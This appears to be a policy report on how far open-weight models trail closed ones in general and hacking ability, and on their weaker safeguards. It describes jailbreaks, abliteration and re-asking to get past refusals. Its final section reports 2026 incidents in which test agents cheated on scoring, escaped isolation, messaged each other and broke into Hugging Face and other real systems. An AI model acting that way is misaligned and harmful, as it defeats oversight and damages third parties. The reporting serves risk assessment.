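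An outsider usually can't see a closed model's full list of probabilities, but they can send it many questions, save the answers and train a student model on those. The answers give the student less information per word than the probabilities would, although the closed model's worked solutions can still be much better training material than ordinary web pages.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer weights, and training it took only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. If better methods alone cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a reduction that large would take about three years.

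The 3% leaves out the earlier cost of training the teacher. Distillation also helps developers copy existing abilities much more than it helps anyone reach new ones, so it speeds up the access effect without doing much for the leader.

Followers also learn from published methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta had used about 31 million hours, on better chips, for a Llama model that performed no better. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the saving to DeepSeek's methods, such as running only part of the network for each token, though it notes that some people doubt the company's figures. Even when a leader publishes nothing, rivals learn from its success that the goal is achievable and worth paying for.

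Secret methods seem to matter less for building the leading model than for building cheap ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among major developers over the study period, and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. Shared and proprietary methods contributed about equally. A small company with a good secret method can therefore match an earlier model for much less money than the published research would suggest.

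A follower can also spend less on training by spending more each time someone uses the model. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. According to Epoch AI, this made early reasoning models perform as well on hard science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with roughly ten times the compute, but the user pays for the extra steps. In one comparison by Scher, a newer Qwen model outperformed an older one despite using about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote much more.

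That cost may not deter a criminal. Scher cites research in which language models produced working exploits for about $24 each, and even the roughly $1,000 that Epoch AI paid for each of its Firefox exploits is little compared with what a thief might steal. The cost would matter more to someone who needed to attack thousands of different targets.

### Improvements that only work in large models

In the arithmetic so far, we have assumed that a better method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. Sanderson and colleagues think this is true only of what they call compute-independent advances. Compute-dependent advances help large models a great deal but do little for small ones, or even make them worse. To compare methods, they divide the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance by the compute the new one needs.

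The researchers tested several methods on small language models of two sizes. Three compute-independent methods together gave a one-time gain of 3.5×. They classified the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, as compute-dependent and estimated its gain at 20× to 50× from published results. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of the researchers, suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

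These experiments were tiny by modern standards. The model Josephson described had 165 million weights, and the team classified the methods partly by reading earlier research. But another experiment supports the same conclusion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM, and found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Epoch AI warns that this work also used small models and extrapolated the results to training runs with about 100,000 times as much compute.

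If the finding holds, it strengthens the performance effect. Leaders get the biggest gains from new methods, and only they can afford to discover some of them. An individual training a small model gains much less from the same methods.

Scale-dependent progress offers less protection against another large company. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important methods were compute-dependent, and DeepSeek had enough chips to use them. Such progress makes it harder for criminals to train dangerous models at home, but they may not need to if a company like DeepSeek publishes its model's weights.

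### Will small developers catch up completely?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small fixed budgets will eventually have models almost as good as the leader's. They start from a formula for loss:

loss = 1070 × *C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

The loss cannot fall below 1.7, however much compute *C* the developer uses. Multiplying compute by ten removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, whether the developer is spending thousands of dollars or billions. Each tenfold increase leaves less of that loss to remove, so the next one brings a smaller improvement.

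They then compare two developers who both start with $1,000. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold, but the leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. Under their formula, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it has shrunk to about 0.09, even though the leader is spending roughly $340 million and the other developer is still spending $1,000.

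The timing depends heavily on the formula, and with an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the gap keeps growing for about ten years. The formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data generated by other models. Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, the best models that were cheap to run had nearly caught up with the best models overall. But when they used the number of weights as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap between small and large models seemed to stay constant or even grow.

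The leader has the better model both in this account and under the performance effect, but the two accounts differ on how much that lead is worth. Pilz and colleagues had already allowed that the gap could close where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better.

Gundlach and Lynch later qualified their argument in a paper with other researchers, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that the gap must close on any measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score. If the measure has no maximum, the gap generally closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow.

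Whether the small model is catching up therefore depends on whether the models are compared on single steps or on whole tasks. Suppose the small model makes a mistake on 0.7% of the steps in a task and the large one on 0.1%, which is about the ratio the loss formula gives after ten years. Few users would notice the difference on a single step. But if one mistake ruins the whole task, the small model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 99 steps, while the large one has the same chance with 693. Over time, the difference on a single step shrinks towards zero, while the difference in the length of task they can finish keeps growing.

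Many dangerous capabilities are more like fixed thresholds. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key stages of making a weapon, or reproduce a known software flaw, further improvement may add little to the harm. Fogelson and colleagues expect cheap models to reach these thresholds eventually. That follows from the access effect alone, even if the leader's advantage in other respects keeps growing forever.

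The leader's advantage still matters for defence. Fogelson and colleagues point out that an attack's speed, number of targets and ability to adapt to a defender may have no useful maximum, so a leader might keep the head start it needs to fix software flaws first. Pilz and colleagues note that even near a performance ceiling, the leader could run more copies of its model, or run them faster. But whoever has the best defensive model would also have to use it to protect everyone else.

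## How far open models trail in general ability

The best open-weight models trail by much less than the three years that a hundredfold difference in budget would suggest. Recent estimates of the lag range from about two months to about a year, and much of the disagreement comes from how people measure it.

### Reading a lag off a chart

On a chart with release dates along the bottom and test scores up the side, an open model's lag is the horizontal distance, in months, back to the first closed model that scored at least as high. The gap in points is a separate measure, the vertical distance up to the score of the best closed model available on the open model's release date.

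Epoch's charts use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 points in a table that Epoch AI published that May. The first closed model to reach that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out five months earlier, on 18 November 2025. The best closed model when Kimi K2.6 came out was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, about six points higher.

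A small difference in score can greatly change a single estimate like this. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.7 points less, the first closed model to reach its score would have been GPT-5, and the lag would have been over eight months. The uncertainty in Kimi K2.6's score is much larger than that, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3.

Epoch AI deals with this partly by averaging. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it measured how far the best open model then available trailed closed models. It also re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months.

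Under the 5% rule, an open model can count as having caught up even if it is probably still worse. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. A cautious government might plan around four months anyway, since it can't be sure the open model is worse.

### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

According to TIME, Epoch estimated in November 2024 that open models were about a year behind. Most later estimates are shorter, including those from the following three sources. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) gives the overall view of a developer of open models at the research institute Ai2. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page, applies the horizontal-line method to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues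 (2026) chose their own benchmarks and ran most of them.

| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | TIME, reporting Epoch's work | The best open and closed models | About a year |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI scores since January 2023 | 3 to 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), or 7 points |
| February 2026 | Lambert | General judgement | About 6 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI scores since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
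| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Coding, web research and other long tasks | 4.8 to 6 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Questions about photos of half-built IKEA furniture | About 7 months |

Newer ECI scores from Epoch AI fit the same range. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, was 6.9 months behind the first closed model to reach its level. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind.

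Part of the fall in open models' lag, from a year in 2024 to about three months in 2025, comes from a change in how the lag is measured. TIME reported that Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Yet Epoch AI also rated Llama 3.1 405B on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, which was a month old.

Both can be true because the best closed models hardly improved between March 2023 and June 2024, rising from about 126 points to 130. A model that matched GPT-4 was therefore also close to the newest closed model. Cloutier and colleagues explain that OpenAI spent this period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. The short lag in mid-2024 had as much to do with this slow progress in closed models as with how quickly open models improved.

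The choice of index can matter even more. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026, was 2.2 months behind closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, the smallest gap that *How far behind is open-source AI?* records. On the ECI, it was more than eight months behind GPT-5, the first closed model to reach its score.

### Are open models catching up faster?

Cloutier and colleagues claim that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). For each era, they chose benchmarks that people cared about at the time and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model.

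In the reasoning era, an open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the agent era, open models matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 after 6 months. If the lag really halves with each era, it would have been about 17 months in the first era.

This trend covers three eras, and it doesn't hold up well on the ECI, where DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after only 4.3 months and Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8, so the catch-up time didn't fall. The first era is also doubtful, because GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but the two models were almost level on the ECI.

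Lambert thinks people overstate how fast open models are gaining. He expects the best ones to stay six to nine months behind. He is surprised that the gap hasn't widened, given how much more the leading American companies can spend on computing and data.

### Matching an old level and matching today's best

These lags all measure how long ago closed models first reached the level that open models have just reached. But when a new closed model appears, a government wants to know how long others will take to match it, and nobody can measure that until one of them has. Averaging only the completed catch-ups leaves out the levels that no open model has reached yet, and some of those may take the longest.

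We can still roughly estimate the lag from the gap in points. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was about five points ahead. According to Epoch AI, the leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. If open models improve at that rate, they will need another 4.4 months to match Claude Fable 5, for a total lag of a little under six months.

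The same arithmetic helps explain how a four-month lag and an eight-point gap can both be right. At 14 points a year, eight points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the six-month average Epoch found when it didn't count near-ties as matches.

An open model can gain a dangerous ability, such as building a certain kind of exploit, by reaching the level at which the leading model first had it, even if the leading model has improved since.

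### Private tests show a longer lag

Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark. A developer might train on them by accident or write practice tasks that closely resemble them. Its model could then do well on the benchmark without being as good at other work. This is harder with a private benchmark, because the people who run it keep the questions secret.

In 2026, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. The gap is the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same, with scores usually spaced five percentage points apart. Measured this way, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

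Part of the longer lag could be measurement error. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese open models through third-party hosting companies, and bugs in those companies' software can lower the scores. Some of the private benchmarks were also not completely private. OpenAI had access to material from one, the mathematics test FrontierMath, which may have made closed models look better than they were.

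Even so, benchmarks do seem to understate how far open models trail. Epoch AI accepts that its four-month estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests but still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, which they attribute largely to the limits of benchmarks and partly to Anthropic's better products.

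The gap could be even larger in real work than on the private tests. The big companies with closed models have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers, and they probably care less about benchmark scores. Performance in real work also matters for misuse, because a criminal needs a model that works on real targets. On hacking tests, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by six to seven months, again longer than its general estimate.

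### When does the clock start?

Estimates of the lag usually start at the closed model's release, but the model exists before then. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They assume that Anthropic finished training its more recent Mythos model in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5.

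The lag is much longer when counted from the end of the closed model's training rather than from its release. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release, but about 23 months after OpenAI finished training it. A delay of 114 days between training and release would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months. Epoch AI also notes that closed companies don't always release their best models, and its index can't include a model without enough public test results.

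The right starting point for measuring the lag depends on the danger. For escape or theft, it is when the original model first exists. For the time the public has to prepare for an open version, the months before the original model's release count only if the developer uses them to help others prepare.

### Downloading a model is easier than running it

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, but few people own a computer that can run it. The model has about 753 billion weights and needs 1,508 gigabytes of memory in its full form (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). It can be compressed by storing each weight less precisely. The smallest version takes 217 gigabytes, but its quality is noticeably lower. A less compressed version takes 467 gigabytes and would just fit on a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, which costs a little over €10,000.

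That is too much for most people but not for a small company or a successful criminal group. Cornelißen doubts that the release helps attackers much, because anyone with the right hardware could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. This seems too relaxed, since an attacker would have to get around the commercial model's safeguards.

In August 2025, Epoch AI looked at models that fit on a single gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The largest model it included had about 33 billion weights, less than a twentieth as many as GLM-5.3. On four measures of general ability, the best of these small models matched the leading models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

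Open models can catch up quickly, as they did on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In early 2025, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's o1 had beaten the best downloadable model by 20 percentage points. By July, about seven months after o1 came out, a downloadable model from LG with 32 billion weights scored 74%, just below o1's 75%.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Recent ECI scores also suggest a longer lag. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, was a year behind the first closed model to reach its score. Google's Gemma 4 31B, from the same month, was more than 15 months behind. For models that run at home, a year now looks more like a typical lag than a maximum.

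### Is one or two years still a good assumption?

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues estimated a lag of one to two years. For open-weight models, that is now too long if we count from the closed model's release. A better guess for general ability is about six months, with a plausible range of four to ten months depending on the test. Recent data give very little support for a lag of two years.

A one-year lag is still a reasonable estimate for an open model that has to run on a gaming computer. It can also be right for the largest open models if we use private benchmarks and count from the end of the closed model's training, because a lag of 8 to 10 months plus a delay of almost four months before release comes to about a year. But the public may not hear about the closed model until a third of that year has passed.

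The gap can also be shorter than six months. In July 2024 the best open model roughly matched a closed model released a month earlier, and Epoch AI found that the gap sometimes closed completely.

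## How far open models trail in dangerous skills

A model's general ability is only a rough guide to whether it can break into a company's network or help someone grow a virus. Several organisations have tested hacking skill directly, and they put the best open models of 2026 roughly four to seven months behind closed ones. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for biology or chemistry.

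### Hacking

The most detailed comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out what a program does. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

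At all four levels of difficulty, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking in its time. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore at least seven months, the top of AISI's overall range. The best closed models of the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the attack, according to The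 Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is AISI's American counterpart. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from several hacking tests on one scale. One test, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. For each one, the model gets the flawed software and its fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can.

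On the combined scale, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which again gives a lag of four months. But a four-month lag can mean a large difference in ability. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%. The last two had come out only in April, and AISI says they brought some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, uses longer and more realistic attacks. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 completed none of the multi-stage scenarios. GLM-5.3, released in August, completed 3 of 13 at least once. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical.

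Irregular doesn't convert these results into a time lag, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that closed models began to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That suggests GLM-5.3 trails closed models by at most about eight months.

| Tester | Open model | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
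| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Almost 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32-step network attack | At least 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several tests combined | 4 months |
| NIST, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | 13 multi-stage attacks | No figure, but probably at most 8 months |

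### Why the estimates differ

The length of the task seems to matter most. On The Last Ones, a 32-step test, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then got stuck. Irregular also found that GLM-5.2's techniques were about as sophisticated as those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but that it couldn't carry them through a long attack. A slightly higher chance of error at each step makes a big difference over a long task. AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

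The relevant lag therefore depends on the attacker. A professional criminal can plan an attack and give the model one step at a time, so the four-month lag on short tasks matters more. A novice needs the model to run the whole attack, and open models are further behind at that.

Open models are improving quickly. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a multi-step cyberattack exercise. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the attack in one of ten runs (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of their ten runs.

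One success in ten is weak evidence about how reliable Kimi K3 is, because its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. There are also few scenarios, so AISI gives its simulated networks less weight than its 70 short tasks.

As with general ability, a small difference in score can change the estimated lag by months. GLM-5.2 is four months behind if it matches Claude Opus 4.6, but nearly seven if it only matches Claude Opus 4.5. This difference could account for most of the disagreement.

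The token limit could also affect the estimate, since a model that works slowly might need more tokens to finish. To check, AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task on a larger set of 96 tasks. The open models still matched the same closed ones, so its four-month estimate doesn't seem to depend on the limit.

But comparing models at the same number of tokens ignores their prices. A 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude. Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and on a real network each failure might alert someone. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all the models would probably do worse against a well-defended company.

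Testers can also get different results from the same model. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one. AISI did not specially tune its set-up for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Z.AI, by contrast, ran a hacking test called CyberGym on GLM-5.3 at maximum reasoning effort with no time limit, according to its model card. A serious attacker would also try to get the best performance from a model.

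Some successes reflect memory as well as skill. In one set of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws deliberately added to open-source code. Pogorelec reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Such memory would help less with a flaw that had always been in the code. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, though, so it's unclear whether reliance on memory makes the lag look shorter than it is.

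These differences make it hard to say whether hacking ability spreads faster or slower than general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind at hacking but six months behind overall, while Epoch AI found a longer lag for hacking than for general ability. A reasonable estimate is that the open models of mid-2026 trail by four to seven months in hacking, closer to four for short tasks and closer to seven for long attacks.

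AISI also warns that its result can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the big jump that closed models made in April. An early sign is that four months later, GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests of exploit building.

### Safeguards are further behind

Open models catch up in skill but not in protection against misuse. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, it refused most of them, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no obviously malicious purpose, so a criminal can get this help by not mentioning the crime.

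In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused no tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got around this by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and GLM-5.3 refused nothing in Irregular's scenarios.

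Refusals in open models have improved in some ways. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* describes an earlier CAISI evaluation in which DeepSeek's models complied with 95% to 100% of harmful requests when testers used public jailbreaks, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. GLM-5.2 resisted such jailbreaks moderately well, and using them often made its answers less detailed. The company Reflection reports in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its own open model, Beam, refuses or redirects 89% of harmful requests on average.

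However, these results cover only requests typed into an unmodified model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic edited GLM-5.3's weights to suppress its refusals, a technique called abliteration, and found that the model could still do most of its normal work. CAISI therefore treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easy the model is to misuse.

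Open models' lag in safeguards is partly permanent, because their developers could match closed ones in refusal training within months but could never match them in monitoring and account bans.

Closed models' safeguards fail too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A universal jailbreak is a wording that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests.

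Public safety plans have also come later than the capabilities. Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. It delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for more safety testing and has since written a framework with Concordia AI.

### Biology and chemistry

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was "a few months" behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. This is the closest thing to a measured lag in biology, but The Next Web's account of the finding includes no scores and no separate figure for biology. There seems to be no estimate even this specific for chemical weapons.

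CAISI's report includes a biology test, in which GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. A model that confidently made up a laboratory procedure could score as highly as one that gave a correct procedure, so the test is evidence about a model's safeguards rather than its skill in biology.

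Ordinary science tests can't settle how far open models trail either. On GPQA Diamond, which includes graduate-level biology and chemistry, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. With all three scores near the top, the test can't show which model would be more useful in a laboratory.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that come closer to practical work. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models help with laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, compared with human experts. Another benchmark tests models on multi-step tasks, such as programming a robot to handle liquids. *ABC-Bench* (2026), by that benchmark's developers, reports that models already match or beat experts on some tasks.

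Someone could measure the lag by running these tests on the main open and closed models and comparing release dates. Reflection's report compares Beam with other open models on virology questions, but that doesn't show how far open models trail closed ones.

The companies' own safety assessments could be another starting point. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic applies extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because it might help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. OpenAI puts GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biological and chemical risk. If outside testers applied the same standards to open models, we would know better when those models reached these levels.

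The most capable open model might not be the most dangerous one in biology. Marshall and colleagues worry that someone could ask different models for different parts of a dangerous procedure, depending on what each refuses. A weaker model could then supply the one detail that a stronger model withheld.

### Why hacking is a poor guide to other dangers

AISI says its results don't apply to other capabilities. One reason is that hacking overlaps with programming, which open developers work hard on because customers want it. Reflection, for example, built Beam for coding, reasoning and tasks that use tools. Developers can also test programs automatically, thousands of times a day. Testing a laboratory procedure takes much longer, so open models could trail by longer in practical biology than in hacking.

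Developers could lengthen open models' lag further by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Marshall and colleagues think only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe, so a developer could remove it and still have a useful model for scientists. Hacking knowledge is much harder to remove this way, because the knowledge needed to fix a flaw is often the same knowledge needed to exploit it.

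Much biological knowledge is in published papers that every developer can use. An open model might therefore have no lag in explaining known methods but still be far behind in helping someone carry them out.

Even if we measured that lag well, we wouldn't know when an attack became possible, because an attacker also has to do the laboratory work. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial that tested whether language models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory tasks relevant to virology. It found no statistically significant benefit overall, although it found signs that the models helped with individual steps. So many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The best open models are now better in general than the closed models of mid-2025, so the trial offers little reassurance about the models people can download today.

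## Harm done by the newest models on their own

How quickly dangerous skills spread matters most when someone has to get hold of a model to misuse it. In 2026, leading models also did harm that nobody had asked for, mostly while companies or government testers were measuring the models' hacking ability.

This harm could have come from a new level of ability, careless tests, or the number of times the models ran. The cause affects whether the cheaper models that follow are likely to do similar harm. They will probably gain the ability within months, and anyone can run a careless test, but few organisations can afford to run thousands of copies at once.

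### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of the damage at Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as an internal research model similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that played a smaller part in the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other copies of itself, and only a few employees used it.

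OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and offline. But about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

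The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. Those 198 included 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Many agents had already worked out the hidden codes by a shortcut, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the codes. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

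The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also misused an account at another company, broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

New ability was part of the cause, because the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private data to a public page, but the research model worked out most of the break-in. Since the two models are similar in size, the research model's training in persistence and teamwork may have mattered more than its scale. A law based on training compute could easily treat the two models alike.

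The test was also careless. Reducing the models' safeguards is normal in such tests, but OpenAI also hadn't turned on the system that monitors the agents' written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall over 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Both figures are OpenAI's own estimates, made after it knew what to look for.

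Staff missed earlier warnings too. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July.

The large number of agents made all of this worse. One agent set up the main message board, and over 50 others were using it within a few hours. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused because they considered it unethical. With tens of thousands of agents, a few were likely to try something unusual, and the message board let their discoveries spread to the rest, so each agent's chance of causing harm depended heavily on what the others did.

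METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that they couldn't have reached alone. An individual with a downloaded model couldn't pay to run nearly this many agents, but a large company or a government could.

The investigation had limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though METR says no undisclosed redaction affected its conclusions. METR didn't investigate the earlier warnings or how OpenAI responded, so the account of both comes only from OpenAI.

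### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own hacking test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, they did have access. The three cases involved different models:

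- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public code library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials Mythos 5 then used to get further in.
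- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

A new level of ability doesn't explain these cases well. Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and didn't exploit any complex flaws. A later open-weight model with the same instructions and internet connection could probably have done similar damage.

The number of runs matters more. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a tester who ran the models a few hundred times would probably have seen nothing wrong. This resembles the earlier hypothetical case of many models that are each only slightly dangerous.

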